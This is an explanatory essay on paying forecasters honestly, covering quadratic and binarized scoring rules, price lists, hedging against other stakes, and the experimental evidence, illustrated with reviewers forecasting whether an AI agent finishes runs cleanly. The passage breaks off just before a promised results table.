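The company could correct a reviewer's reports if it knew how they differ from the reviewer's beliefs. Sonnemans and Offerman presented a method for this in *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?* (2001), and a more general one with Gijs van de Kuilen and Peter Wakker in *A truth serum for non-Bayesians* (2009). The reviewer first makes forecasts under the quadratic rule for events with known chances, such as draws from a bag. Suppose they report 74% when the true chance is 80%. If they later report 74% for the agent, the company records 80%.

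The company can use this method without a theory of why reports differ from beliefs, but it needs enough answers from each reviewer to draw a whole curve. It must also assume that the reviewer distorts forecasts about an agent in the same way as forecasts about a bag. The method fails wherever the curve is flat. Some theories of choice predict that people with different beliefs near 50% will all report exactly 50%, in which case the company can't infer their beliefs from their reports.

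Andersen and colleagues used a statistical model instead. In the week before the US presidential election of 2008, they had 140 students in Florida forecast the result, the margin of victory and some other events. Half the students earned money under the quadratic rule and half under the linear rule. Each student also made 45 choices between gambles with known chances and prizes from $0 to $100, the same range as for the forecasts. The researchers then used the model to estimate the students' risk attitudes and beliefs together. The estimated beliefs differed greatly from what the reports would imply if everyone were risk-neutral.

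This approach also shows how uncertain the corrected belief is. A report of 67% implies a belief of 67% if the reviewer is risk-neutral and 72% if they have square-root utility. If the gambles don't rule out either possibility, the company can only estimate a range.

Sessions for this correction lasted about two hours, and students earned about $90 on average. A company could do this for a small research project, but it is hardly practical for a reviewer with forty runs to assess by the end of the day. The answer also depends on the theory of choice behind the model. *Eliciting Beliefs* (Andersen, Fountain and colleagues, 2007), which reports an earlier experiment, called such inferences "fragile" because the analyst has to commit to a theory before recovering any beliefs.

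### Paying in chances of a prize

The company doesn't need to correct for utility if it pays in chances of winning a prize instead of in money. The statistician Cedric Smith proposed this in 1961, and in 1979 Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf proposed lottery tickets as rewards in bargaining experiments. Franklin Allen applied the idea to forecasts of yes-or-no events in 1987. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) extended it to many other kinds of forecast and gave the method its present name. The rule converts a forecaster's score into a chance of winning a fixed prize.

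Suppose the prize is $10 and the reviewer reports an 80% chance that the agent will finish cleanly. After the run, the company calculates the squared error, which is 0.04 if the agent finished cleanly and 0.64 if it didn't. A computer then draws a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The reviewer wins the $10 if the squared error is below that number, and otherwise gets nothing. The chance of winning is therefore 96% after a clean run and 36% after a failed one.

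The curve of the reviewer's utility no longer matters, because the reviewer can end up with only two amounts of money. If w is the overall chance of winning, expected utility is

w × u($10) + (1 − w) × u($0) = u($0) + w × [u($10) − u($0)].

The report doesn't affect the amount in square brackets, which is positive for anyone who prefers more money to less. The best report is therefore the one with the highest chance of winning. That chance depends on the report exactly as the average payment did under the original quadratic rule, so the honest report is best.

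A reviewer who believes 80% has an 84% chance of winning if they report honestly, 83.6% if they report 74%, and 75% if they report 50%. When the company paid in money, a report of 50% guaranteed $75. With lottery tickets, the same report leaves a one-in-four chance of getting nothing, so a cautious reviewer can't avoid risk with any report.

Hossain and Okui show that the trick also works for other measures of error, such as absolute error, which elicits a median. Sandroni and Shmaya apply the same principle to a "truth serum" that the psychologist Dražen Prelec devised for questions whose answers nobody can check. But the random number must be able to exceed the largest possible error, which is easy to arrange for probabilities but harder for quantities with no upper limit.

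### The assumption that remains

The reviewer's overall chance of winning combines their belief about the agent with the known chances from the computer: 0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 36% = 84%. The proof assumes that the reviewer treats this mixture exactly like a plain 84% chance. Healy calls this assumption subjective-objective reduction.

Someone could easily violate it. Suppose the reviewer thinks about the clean run and the failed run separately, and each known chance feels to them like its square root, so that 36% feels like 60% and 96% feels like 98%. If the reviewer then averages these felt chances, weighting them by their own belief about the agent, they face the same calculation as the person with square-root utility, and their best report is again 74%.

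Hossain and Okui describe their requirements as mild. The person must have beliefs that behave like probabilities, and must prefer a higher overall chance of the prize to a lower one. They prove that the rule then works even for many people who violate expected utility theory, including people who distort the overall chance of winning, provided that losing doesn't feel like a gain. This is consistent with Healy's point, because Hossain and Okui's theorems apply to people who work out the overall chance first and then distort it, while the reviewer in the example distorts the chances first and then averages them.

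In 1999 Reinhard Selten, Abdolkarim Sadrieh and Klaus Abbink gave reason to doubt that lottery tickets would work. They reported that paying people in lottery tickets made them behave less like risk-neutral decision makers than paying them in money did. Their experiment did not involve scoring rules, however, so the method still needed to be tested on forecasts.

### Two experiments with urns

Hossain and Okui ran such a test at Hokkaido University with 153 students and described it in a working paper, *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (2009). The students saw the make-up of an urn with 100 red, blue and black balls and reported the chance of drawing a certain colour. After ten practice rounds, each student made one paid forecast under the quadratic rule and one under the binarized rule. The researchers set the prizes so that an honest report would earn the same on average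 under both.

The mean squared error was 170 under the quadratic rule and 106 under the binarized rule, or typical errors of about 13 and 10 percentage points. A difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time (p = 0.044). Reports rose by only 0.84 points for each one-point rise in the true probability under the quadratic rule, compared with 0.92 under the binarized rule.

The students had also stated the lowest sure sum they would accept instead of each of five gambles. Those who gave more cautious answers reported probabilities closer to 50% under the quadratic rule, but not under the binarized rule. This is better evidence for the theory than the difference in accuracy, because it links the distortion to risk aversion and shows that the link disappears when the payment rule changes.

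The improvement was uneven, though. According to the researchers' fitted lines, the average report for a true chance of 20% was about 25% under the quadratic rule and 21% under the binarized rule. For a true chance of 80%, the averages were almost the same, at 75.5% and 76%. Reports under the binarized rule still differed from the true chances by more than random variation would explain.

Hossain and Okui also dropped about a tenth of the observations as missing or abnormal. Their main criterion, as Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh describe it in *Replication* (2020), removed reports that were off by more than 20 points unless they lay between the truth and 50%. This rule makes any pull towards 50% look stronger, but Hossain and Okui applied it to both payments and say that other criteria gave similar results.

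Erkal and colleagues were more concerned that each student had read the instructions for both rules together, and so might have guessed what the researchers were comparing and answered to please them. In their own experiment at the University of Melbourne, half of the 120 participants started with the binarized rule and half with the quadratic rule, and the main analysis used only this first part. Each person saw five urns of 100 balls, of which 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 were red. Erkal and colleagues excluded nobody, and they sorted participants by risk attitude using nine choices between a sure sum and a gamble.

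The table shows the results for the four urns that were not evenly split. A perfectly accurate forecaster's forecasts would be 32.5 percentage points away from 50% on average.

| | Average error, binarized | Average error, quadratic | Distance from 50%, binarized | Distance from 50%, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse (72 people) | 9 | 15 | 25 | 19 |
| Risk-neutral (31) | 12 | 10 | 23 | 26 |
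| Risk-loving (17) | 11 | 11 | 21 | 29 |

The binarized rule helped the risk-averse participants, as theory predicts, and the differences were statistically significant (p = 0.001 for accuracy and 0.004 for distance from 50%). The differences in the other two groups were not significant, though these groups were small. Across all participants, the average error was about 10 points under the binarized rule and 13 under the quadratic rule (p = 0.05).

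Risk aversion over money only partly explains why reports lean towards 50%. Changing the payment moved risk-averse participants' reports six points further from 50%, but they were still more than seven points closer to it than honest reports would have been. Risk-neutral participants also reported too close to 50% under both payments. Carelessness or confusion may explain some of this, but later experiments found that people can misreport under the binarized rule even when they know exactly how it pays.

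### When risk aversion does little harm

Risk aversion doesn't distort every type of forecast. In a second experiment, Hossain and Okui asked 62 students in Hong Kong to estimate a company's earnings from ten analysts' forecasts, and the two rules produced almost equally accurate estimates. Sudipto Bhattacharya and Paul Pfleiderer had predicted this in 1985, showing that a risk-averse person whose belief about a quantity is symmetrical still does best under the quadratic rule by reporting the mean. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions with Binary Lotteries*, note that, in theory, risk attitudes should also have surprisingly little effect when people report a whole distribution over a continuous quantity.

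So risk aversion may matter less when the company asks about a share of runs, but this depends on the reviewer's beliefs. Ana sees a separate 20% risk in each run, so her beliefs about the number of clean runs in 20 are nearly symmetrical. With square-root utility and a quadratic payment in money, she would still report almost exactly 16. Ben expects either 20 clean runs or none, so he faces the same gamble as in a single run and would lower his forecast to 14.7. The company would get different forecasts from two people who both expect 16 clean runs on average.

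### The price list

The other way to remove the effect of risk aversion began as a method for measuring what something is worth to a person. Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak proposed it in 1964, and it is known by their initials, BDM. Healy (2020), in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, presents it as a list of questions, each offering a choice between a cheeseburger and an amount of money, which rises from one cent to $20 in one-cent steps. The person names the price at which they would switch to the money. The experimenter then picks one question at random and gives the person what they chose in that question.

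To measure a belief, the experimenter replaces the cheeseburger with a bet on an event, and the sums of money with known chances of winning the same prize. David Grether proposed this in 1981, several others came up with it independently, and Edi Karni gave it a formal treatment in 2009. Economists call the result a price list. For the reviewer it would have 100 rows:

| Row | Option A | Option B |
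|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 if the agent finishes cleanly | $10 with a 1% chance |
| 2 | $10 if the agent finishes cleanly | $10 with a 2% chance |
| … | … | … |
| 80 | $10 if the agent finishes cleanly | $10 with an 80% chance |
| … | … | … |
| 100 | $10 if the agent finishes cleanly | $10 with a 100% chance |

A reviewer who believes the probability is 80% prefers the bet on the agent in rows 1 to 79, is indifferent in row 80, and prefers the known chance from row 81 on. They only have to state the switching point, and the company fills in their choice in each row.

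Suppose the reviewer reports their true belief, 80%. The company picks one of the first 80 rows with probability 0.8, and the reviewer then has an 80% chance of the prize by their own estimate. Otherwise it picks a row from 81 to 100, where the known chance averages 90.5%. The overall chance is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 90.5% = 82.1%. If the reviewer reports 60% instead, the overall chance drops to 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 80.5% = 80.2%.

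Ignoring the rounding to whole rows, a reviewer who believes p and reports q has an overall chance of

qp + (1 − q)(1 + q)/2 = (1 + p²)/2 − (q − p)²/2.

The last term is half the quadratic penalty. The list gives the reviewer the same chances as a fair coin toss that leads to the binarized quadratic rule on heads and a simple bet on the agent on tails. The simple bet doesn't depend on the report, so it doesn't affect which report is best, but including it halves the incentive. A company would need a $20 prize on the list to match the incentive from a $10 prize under the binarized rule.

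### Why the list needs a weaker assumption

The calculation above averages over the rows and mixes the reviewer's belief with known chances, which is just what people may fail to do under the binarized rule. Healy's argument is that the reviewer doesn't have to do it here. Compare what a reviewer who believes 80% gets from switching after row 80 and after row 60:

| Row the company picks | Switching after row 80 | Switching after row 60 |
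|---|---|---|
| 1 to 60 | bet on the agent | bet on the agent |
| 61 to 79 | bet on the agent | a known chance of 61% to 79% |
| 80 | bet on the agent | a known chance of 80% |
| 81 to 100 | a known chance of 81% to 100% | a known chance of 81% to 100% |

Whichever row comes up, the reviewer likes what the honest answer gives them at least as much as what the lower switching point gives them, and in rows 61 to 79 they like it better. The lower switching point is therefore a dominated option, meaning it is never better than the honest answer and sometimes worse. The reviewer will answer honestly as long as they never choose a dominated option. They only have to decide which of two ways of winning $10 they prefer in each row, without averaging anything or knowing how likely each row is.

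Healy shows that this is a strictly weaker requirement. Anyone who combines subjective and known chances as the binarized rule assumes will also avoid dominated options on the list, but someone can avoid dominated options without combining chances that way. The reviewer for whom 36% feels like 60% is an example. If their belief is 80% in Healy's sense, they are indifferent between the bet on the agent and a known 80% chance, however large that chance feels, so they switch at row 80.

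Both options need to pay the same prize so that risk aversion doesn't affect the answer. In the 2007 experiment by Andersen and colleagues, people chose which of two outcomes to bet on with each of nine imaginary bookmakers, who offered different odds. This also produces a switching point, but the payouts vary with the odds, so risk aversion pushes the apparent belief away from 50%. With square-root utility of the payout, someone who believes the favourite has a 75% chance would keep betting on it until the odds implied 90%.

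The list also has limits. Healy points out that a person who reduces every chain of chances to a single chance, and never chooses a dominated option, must obey expected utility theory. An experimenter who thinks people reduce chances but doubts that they obey expected utility theory therefore has no reason to trust the list. People may also dislike unknown odds, so a reviewer who thinks a clean run is 80% likely might switch at row 70 because they prefer stated odds. The company could check for this with a second list that pays if the run fails. If the reviewer switches there at row 10, the two answers add up to 80% instead of 100%.

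Lists can also measure other features of a belief. To find the median number of clean runs in 20, the company could offer a choice in each row m between $10 if at least m runs are clean and $10 with a 50% chance. Ana would switch after row 16, while Ben would choose the bet on the agent in all 20 rows. The company can find other percentiles by changing the 50%. These lists require nothing more of forecasters than the original list does, but a list for the mean again requires them to average chances.

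### A number, a clock or a menu

Karni described two ways of running the method without showing a list. In one, the person states a number, and the experimenter draws a random chance of winning. If the drawn chance is higher than the stated number, the person gets that chance; otherwise they get the bet on the event. In the other, a clock counts up from zero, and the person stops it when they would rather have the chance on display than the bet. If the clock stops by itself first, at a random point, the person gets the bet.

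Hao and Houser (2011), in *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents*, compared the two with 130 students at George Mason University. Each student knew that bag A held ten chips, two of them white (three for half the students). Bag B held between one and nine white chips, each number equally likely. A white chip was worth $10 and a black one $1. Some students stated the smallest number of white chips for which they would switch to bag B. The others watched a screen count up from one at five-second intervals and pressed a key to switch.

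Even after written instructions, which were also read aloud, and a quiz, only 47% of the students who stated a number gave a best answer in the first round, compared with 64% of those who stopped the clock themselves. If a company tells its reviewers only that honesty earns them the most, they may not understand why.

Part of the clock's advantage comes from missing answers. The clock ran out before 39% of the students had answered, and bad answers were more likely to be lost, because someone who picks a number at random will often pick a high one, which the clock seldom reaches. If 47% of people answered correctly and the rest picked at random, this filtering alone would raise the share of correct answers to about 55%. Hao and Houser applied the same filter to the stated numbers and found that they still differed from the clock answers (p = 0.014), so the clock probably also helped some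 people think. The difference between 64% and 47% is only suggestive (p = 0.096). In a second round, when the students had some experience, the figures were 60% and 57%.

The filtering helps only when the true probability is below 50%. If the reviewer believes the probability is 80% and the clock is equally likely to stop at any point, there is an 80% chance that it will stop before the reviewer answers, leaving the company with no forecast. The company would do better to run the clock on the chance that the agent fails, though it would still lose some answers. Hao and Houser suggest asking people to state a number instead when the investigator wants every person's response, as with experts.

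Holt and Smith (2016), in *Belief Elicitation with a Synchronized Lottery Choice Menu*, compared three methods: a quadratic scoring rule, the version of the lottery method in which people state a number, and a two-stage menu of choices that narrows the switching point down to a precise probability. Participants saw coloured marbles from one of two cups with different mixtures and judged the chances out of 100 that it was a particular cup. The menu produced more correct answers and smaller average errors than either of the other methods. Some of the errors must have been bad arithmetic, but all three methods posed the same kind of problem, so the difference between them is evidence for the menu.

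However, Healy describes an experiment he ran with Alexander Brown in which people answered truthfully when each row appeared on its own screen in random order, but not when they saw all the rows on one screen. They seemed to treat the full list as one large decision. Healy continues to recommend the list because the average switching point was still right and asking 100 separate questions is rarely practical.

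Holt argued in 2026 that experimenters should give up "band-aid fixes" for the quadratic rule, meaning both statistical corrections and payment in chances, and use a choice menu instead. Theory supports this, since a menu relies less on people's reasoning than the binarized rule does and needs no separate measurement of risk attitudes. There is less behavioural evidence for it. The urn experiments compared the binarized rule with payment in money, so they don't show whether a menu would have done better still. A menu also doesn't correct for a reviewer's other stakes in the outcome, such as a bonus that depends on the agent's success.

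## Hedging between a forecast and other stakes, 2010 to 2026

Scoring rules, lottery tickets and price lists are meant to reward honesty on the assumption that the forecaster has no other stake in the outcome. A forecaster with such a stake may hedge by reporting a forecast that differs from their belief.

### A forecast as insurance

Suppose a participant in an experiment delegates a task to an AI system and earns $10 if it succeeds. The participant also earns up to $10, under the quadratic rule, for forecasting how likely the system is to succeed. They believe success is 70% likely, and their utility is the square root of their total earnings from the experiment.

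An honest forecast leaves the participant with $19.10 if the system succeeds and $5.10 if it fails. A forecast of 58% leaves them with $18.24 or $6.64. This lowers the average payout by 14 cents but raises the payout after a failure by $1.54. Average utility rises from 3.74 to 3.76, and no other whole-number forecast gives a higher average. Without the delegation bonus, risk aversion alone would lead the same person to report 65%, so the bonus lowers the forecast by a further seven points.

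Whether a stake raises or lowers the report depends on which outcome it rewards. A participant with the same belief who earned $10 if the system failed would report 74%, 16 points more than the one who gains from success. A stake can also bring the report closer to the participant's belief. At a belief of 20%, risk aversion alone raises the report to 26%, while adding the success bonus lowers it to 18%.

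Experimenters often keep the forecast payment small so that it won't disturb the main task. In this example, a smaller payment makes the forecast worse. If the top forecast prize is $1 instead of $10, the best report falls to 40%, because a participant who has lost the bonus has almost nothing and so values each cent of the forecast payment highly.

The forecast payment can also change the decision to delegate. Suppose the participant could do the task by hand for a sure $6.20, and the AI system would attempt it anyway so that the forecast could still earn money. Without a forecast payment, delegating is worth the same to the participant as a sure $4.90, so they work by hand. They would still do so if they were paid for the forecast and always reported honestly. But if they can shade the forecast, their best plan is to delegate and report 58%. The experimenter then sees someone who seems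 to trust the system enough to delegate but rates its chances at 58%, and neither the choice nor the report is a good guide to what that person thinks.

### Two games, one with hedging

Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010), in *Belief elicitation in experiments*, ran the first direct test of whether people hedge between a forecast and other stakes. They recruited 282 students in London and Copenhagen. Some were paid for both a game and a forecast about it. Others were paid at double the exchange rate for only one of the two, chosen at random, which in theory leaves nothing to hedge.

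In the London game, a first mover could stop at once, leaving both players with 10 points, or trust the second mover. The second mover could then share, for 14 points each, or take 17 and leave the first mover with 7. Every student chose what to do as second mover, guessed how many of the nine others in the room had chosen to share, and then chose what to do as first mover. The guess earned up to 15 points under a quadratic rule. A student who wanted to hedge would trust the second mover but give a low guess of how many had shared.

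The researchers found no sign of hedging. When both tasks counted towards payment, 16 of 30 students trusted the second mover, compared with 17 of 30 when only one did. Those who trusted guessed that, on average, 6.13 and 6.18 of the others would share, respectively. Nobody mentioned hedging in the questionnaire, although eight students in the group paid for both tasks said they had made their guess less extreme to reduce the risk in the guess itself. But the incentive to hedge was weak, since a student with typical risk aversion would have gained from it only within a narrow range of beliefs, and a small effect could easily go undetected in groups of 30.

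The Copenhagen game made hedging obvious. Two players each chose X or Y, and earned nothing if they chose the same letter. If they differed, the one who chose X earned 16 points and the other 14. Each player also guessed the other's letter and said how sure they were. A fully confident guess earned 15 points if right and nothing if wrong. A player who chose X and guessed X with full confidence was therefore certain of at least 15 points.

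When both tasks counted, 13 of 40 students combined a choice with a fully confident guess in this way, compared with 12 of 74 when only one task counted. The difference is of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.058 or 0.048, depending on the test), but the students' explanations are more convincing. In the questionnaire, 15 of the 40 described the hedge, and 11 of those 15 had used it. Two of the 74 described it, and neither had used it.

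Some students saw the hedge and turned it down because they preferred to gamble. Others thought the hedge was so obvious that most people would choose X, so they chose Y themselves and confidently guessed that the other players would choose X. This second group reported their beliefs honestly, but the payment had changed what they believed the other players would do. An experimenter who looked only for hedged answers would miss this change in beliefs.

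In further sessions, adding a safe option to the guess nearly eliminated hedging, even though the hedge paid better. People seem to stop looking once they find one easy way to avoid risk. Blanco and colleagues wrote in their 2008 working paper, before the Copenhagen game, that the results "instill confidence" in existing experiments. By 2010 they had narrowed this to experiments in which the chance to hedge is not strong and prominent.

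### Stakes and side bets in Ouagadougou

*Eliciting beliefs: Proper scoring rules, incentives, stakes and hedging* (Armantier and Treich, 2013) reports an experiment in which the opportunity to hedge was visible to participants. According to Armantier and Treich's 2010 working paper, 301 current and former students in Burkina Faso forecast 30 events involving two ten-sided dice, with true chances from 3% to 90%. One event, drawn at random, determined each student's earnings. The quadratic scoring rule paid up to 4,000 CFA francs, about $9 at the time.

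Two groups also received a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event happened. Two others received 2,000 francs and could bet any part of it on the event, at odds that doubled or quadrupled the money. To test the effect of the forecast payment, the researchers raised it tenfold for one group, to slightly more than a new graduate's average monthly salary, and gave another group a flat fee regardless of accuracy.

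The table gives the reports implied by the researchers' fitted curves for the simplest events.

| Group | Report when the true chance is 25% | Report when the true chance is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard forecast payment | 31% | 74% |
| Bonus of 2,000 francs if the event happens | 32% | 69% |
| Bonus of 8,000 francs if the event happens | 32% | 64% |
| Side bet that doubles the money | 36% | 69% |
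| Side bet that quadruples the money | 33% | 64% |
| Tenfold forecast payment | 43% | 61% |
| Flat fee | 27% | 78% |

Hedging explains the direction in which the bonuses moved students' reports better than it explains the size of the change. The bonuses lowered reports for likely events, as the theory predicts, by about five and ten points, but barely changed reports for unlikely ones. The larger bonus should have pushed every report below the true chance, but students still overstated the chance of unlikely events.

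The theory also predicts that, over a range of beliefs, a risk-averse forecaster who can bet on the event will report the probability implied by the bet's odds instead of their own belief. Raising the report and betting on the event both give up some money if the event doesn't happen in return for more if it does, and the forecaster adjusts the two until they offer the same rate of exchange. That rate corresponds to a report of 50% for a bet that doubles the money and 25% for one that quadruples it. Within this range, a forecaster with a different belief would change the bet and leave the report where it is. The students' reports did flatten, though not completely, and the students also bet some money on unlikely events and held some back on likely ones.

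Raising the forecast payment increased the bias. The students moved their reports further towards 50%, apparently because larger sums made them more cautious. The flat fee produced the least biased but noisiest reports, and Armantier and Treich suggest leaving forecasts unpaid if an experimenter can tolerate the noise. That advice applies less well to a reviewer who has to read through an agent's logs, because forecasting the dice required only some arithmetic.

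### Paying for one decision at random

The standard remedy, used by Blanco and colleagues, is to pay for one decision drawn at random. In the delegation example, a coin toss would decide whether the participant receives the delegation bonus or the forecast payment, so a gain on one can't make up for a loss on the other. The best report then rises from 58% to 65%. The remaining five-point gap comes from ordinary risk aversion, and paying for the forecast in chances to win a prize removes that too.

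Healy's *Incentive Compatible Experiments* explains that paying for one decision at random works under a condition called monotonicity, which Yaron Azrieli, Christopher Chambers and Healy established in 2018. Like the price list, it requires that people never choose a dominated option. Here each option is a whole set of answers, and the sets are compared for each decision the experimenter might draw. If experimenters assume only monotonicity, random payment is essentially the only method that guarantees truthful answers to several questions. Paying for every decision requires a different assumption, that a person's favourite options taken one at a time also make up their favourite bundle, and hedging violates it. Even so, in a survey of experiments from 2011, 56% paid for every decision and 25% paid for one at random.

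People sometimes violate monotonicity, as Healy and Brown's participants did when they saw a whole list of choices on one screen. In one row, 70% took the riskier option when only that row counted for payment, but 52% did when any row might count. With each row on its own screen, the figures were 56% and 59%. An experimenter who uses random payment should present the forecast and the main task separately.

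A few of the Copenhagen students hedged even under random payment. By choosing X and guessing X, they ensured that exactly one of their two answers would be right, which gave them a 50% chance of earning something whatever the other player did. They preferred this known chance to one that depended on that player's choice. Blanco and colleagues found ten such people across all their sessions. Healy doubts that this motive matters much, because only about 2% of participants in a later experiment designed to detect it gave answers that fitted it.

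Paying for forecasts in lottery tickets cannot replace the random draw, because participants still have a reason to hedge. Suppose the participant still gets the $10 delegation bonus in cash, and the forecast earns chances of a separate $10 prize. After a success, the prize would raise their earnings from $10 to $20, which adds 1.31 to their utility. After a failure, it would raise them from nothing to $10, which adds 3.16. Because the prize is worth more to them after a failure, someone who believes the chance of success is 70% does best to report 49%. A price list with the same prize also gives 49%. Both reports are further from the 70% belief than the 58% under the ordinary quadratic rule.

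*Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) states the underlying assumption that a person's preferences do not depend on which outcome occurs. Here the prize is worth more after a failure, so the assumption does not hold. Armantier and Treich note that tickets solve the problem only if the experimenter also pays the other stakes in tickets.

### Questions that leave the choice undisturbed

Even random payment fails if the forecast is about the person's own choice. Suppose an agent proposes four fixes for a bug, exactly one of which works, and a reviewer earns $10 for picking it. The reviewer then forecasts whether the pick is right, which pays up to $20 under the quadratic rule. A coin toss decides which of the two payments counts. The reviewer thinks the fixes have chances of 40%, 30%, 30% and 0% of working.

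Picking the most promising fix earns $4 on average if the pick counts and $15.20 if the forecast counts, or $9.60 overall. Picking an obviously broken fix earns nothing if the pick counts, but a forecast of 0% is certain to earn $20 if the forecast counts, so the overall average is $10. Even a risk-neutral reviewer therefore picks the broken fix. The random draw can't prevent this, because the pick determines which forecasting question the reviewer answers.

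Pęski and Stewart work out which questions an experimenter can pay for without causing this. The safest questions are about the payoff the person expects from the task itself, possibly plus an amount that the choice can't affect. In the example, the expected payoff is proportional to the chance that the pick is right, so a suitable payment exists. With a price list, an honest reviewer who thinks the pick has a chance p of being right wins the prize with an overall chance of (1 + p²)/2. That is 58% for the promising fix and 50% for the broken one, so the payment for the forecast now also rewards a good pick.

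Other questions have no suitable payment if the person may report only one number. Pęski and Stewart show that an experimenter cannot pay people to truthfully report the probability that their multiple-choice test score exceeds a cutoff without giving some of them a reason to answer the test differently. The experimenter can, however, pay them to report their expected improvement from one half of the test to the other without this problem.

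Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *How to Ask for Belief Statistics Without Distortion?*, avoid the restriction by asking more questions. Their Counterfactual Scoring Rule asks for a forecast under every action the person could have taken. The total score is

task payoff − sum over all actions of (outcome under that action − forecast for that action)².

The person's chance of a fixed prize rises with this score. In the example, the reviewer would give a probability for each of the four fixes, and the company would score all four forecasts whichever fix the reviewer picked. Picking the broken fix would no longer make forecasting easier, so only the task payoff would affect the pick. Chen and colleagues prove that this method works for any task and any question about an expected value, including the probability of an event.

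The number of questions can be a burden. If there are many actions but few possible states of the world, the experimenter can ask for the whole belief about the states instead of a forecast for each action. The experimenter can also leave out any action whose outcome follows from the others, such as a third action whose result is always the average of the first two. *The Counterfactual Scoring Rule*, a later abstract of the same work, gives the exact minimum number of questions, which is lower when the task payoff already supplies part of the answer.

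A more serious limit for forecasts about AI is that the experimenter has to know what would have happened under the actions not taken. A company can test all four fixes, but if it releases one system to its customers, it usually can't learn how another would have behaved when they used it.

### Stakes that nobody can put in a random draw

A laboratory can leave out its own bonus when it pays for a forecast, but it can't suspend a developer's shares. Suppose a developer has $50,000 in other wealth and holds shares that will be worth $20,000 more if a new system succeeds. If the developer has square-root utility and believes success is 70% likely, the best report under a quadratic payment is 66%, because a dollar is worth more to the developer if the system fails. Raising the top forecast prize from $10 to $100 doesn't change the best report, since either prize is tiny compared with the developer's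 wealth.

Reputation may have the opposite effect. A developer who has promised that the system will work has a reason to sound confident, whatever happens to the shares. Blanco and colleagues cite Edi Karni's example of a surgeon who worries about their reputation when predicting an operation's outcome. Karni and Zvi Safra proved in 1995 that when an experimenter can't observe such stakes, no method based on how people trade off payments can recover their beliefs without bias. According to Armantier and Treich, this holds even if the experimenter knows the person's utility function and can run several experiments.

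Blame can swamp a forecasting bonus even when the forecaster is risk-neutral. Suppose a reviewer can earn up to $10 for a forecast of a clean run, but managers blame reviewers for failures they didn't foresee. The blame is as bad as losing $10 if the reviewer had said 100%, and proportionally less for lower forecasts. Nobody blames a reviewer for a false alarm. If the reviewer believes p and reports q, the part of their expected payoff that depends on the report is

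−10(q − p)² − 10(1 − p)q.

For a reviewer who believes the probability is p, the best report is p − (1 − p)/2, or zero if that is negative. Beliefs of 90%, 70% and 50% become reports of 85%, 55% and 25%. If the blame is as bad as losing $100, a reviewer who believes 70% does best to report 0%. To keep that reviewer's report within five points of their belief, the company would have to raise the top forecast prize to $300 for a single run.

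Blaming reviewers equally for false alarms wouldn't solve the problem. If a forecast of 0% before a clean run also cost $10, and higher forecasts cost proportionally less, the blame would amount to a linear scoring rule. The reviewer who believes 70% would then do best to report 90%. Managers would do better to judge reviewers by the same proper score that determines the bonus.

### When the forecaster can affect the outcome

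Some forecasters can make their forecasts come true. Pęski and Stewart give the example of a builder who asks a contractor how likely the work is to finish on time. They also mention earlier warnings that people who predict they will fail a test might then fail on purpose. An engineer with access to an agent's tools could similarly cause the agent to fail. Under the quadratic rule with a $10 prize, an honest forecast of 70% earns $7.90 on average, whereas a forecast of 0% followed by sabotage earns $10 for certain.

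A price list that offers bets only on success removes the reward for sabotage. Whatever the engineer reports, a success can only improve their chance of the prize. They might still help the agent succeed, which would spoil a test of how well it works unaided. The company should therefore offer the bet on the outcome it wants and control access to the agent during the run.

### Separate roles, disclosure and outside forecasters

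Choosing forecasters who don't build, approve or run the system removes several motives to misreport, but these outsiders may know less. Blanco and colleagues cite a mildly encouraging market experiment by Haruvy and co-authors, in which observers paid only for their forecasts predicted asset prices about as accurately as the traders did. However, that was a simple laboratory market, and an engineer's knowledge of the code is harder to replace.

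Armantier and Treich point out that an outsider with no stake also has little reason to find out more. The outsider may acquire a stake later. Someone who forecasts a system's success and then buys the developer's shares, for example, is then in the same position as the students with side bets. A company that hires outside forecasters would need both to pay them enough to study the system and to bar them from trading on it until the outcome is known.

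A forecaster with a stake in one run of an agent can be paid for forecasting a different run, but this prevents hedging only if they believe the runs' outcomes are independent. Ana sees a separate 20% risk in each run, so a forecast about one can't hedge her stake in another. Ben expects all the runs to go the same way, so he can hedge his stake in one run with a forecast about any other.

Disclosure helps a reader judge which way a forecast may be biased, but it rarely lets them correct for the bias. The developer with $50,000 in other wealth should report 66%, while one with the same shares and belief but only $5,000 should report 51%. A reader who knew about the shares but not the savings could not tell how much to add to the reported figure, and would know even less about what the forecaster's reputation is worth to them. Disclosure is therefore a poor replacement for a forecaster with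 no stake. It is most useful when only insiders know enough to forecast, because the company can then compare insiders whose stakes would bias their forecasts in opposite directions.

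## Do people report honestly under these payments? Experiments of 2020 to 2026

The proofs for the binarized rule and the price list show which report is best for the forecaster, but not whether forecasters make it. In the urn experiments by Hossain and Okui and by Erkal and colleagues, the binarized rule worked better than the quadratic rule, but reports under it still leaned towards 50%. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) found that people report less honestly when they know the rule's incentives than when they don't. Economists have since disagreed about how far this result extends.

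### Two urns and an $8 prize

Experimenters showed students in Pittsburgh a red urn and a blue urn, then picked one at random. They told the students the chance that it was red, which was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%. The students then reported this chance on a slider, so they only had to repeat the number. They made two more reports after seeing balls from the chosen urn, and played ten such rounds. Students could win $8 for their reports under the binarized rule, in which a smaller squared error gives a better chance of winning a fixed prize.

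Each treatment had about 60 students. All were told that reporting their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. The full-information group also read how the prize draw worked and saw their chances of winning change as they moved the slider. After each round, they learned what chance they had earned. A second group had all this and a calculator that combined the two chances into one.

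A third group received no numbers except the size of the prize. They could ask for the payment details at the end, and one of the 60 did. A fourth group read only a description of the draw, in which the computer picks two random numbers. When the urn is red, the student wins if their report is above the lower number, and when it is blue, they win if their report is below the higher one. This draw gives exactly the chances of winning that the binarized rule requires, but few people would work them out.

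The table shows how often the first report differed from the stated chance. The last two columns cover only the urns with a chance other than 50%.

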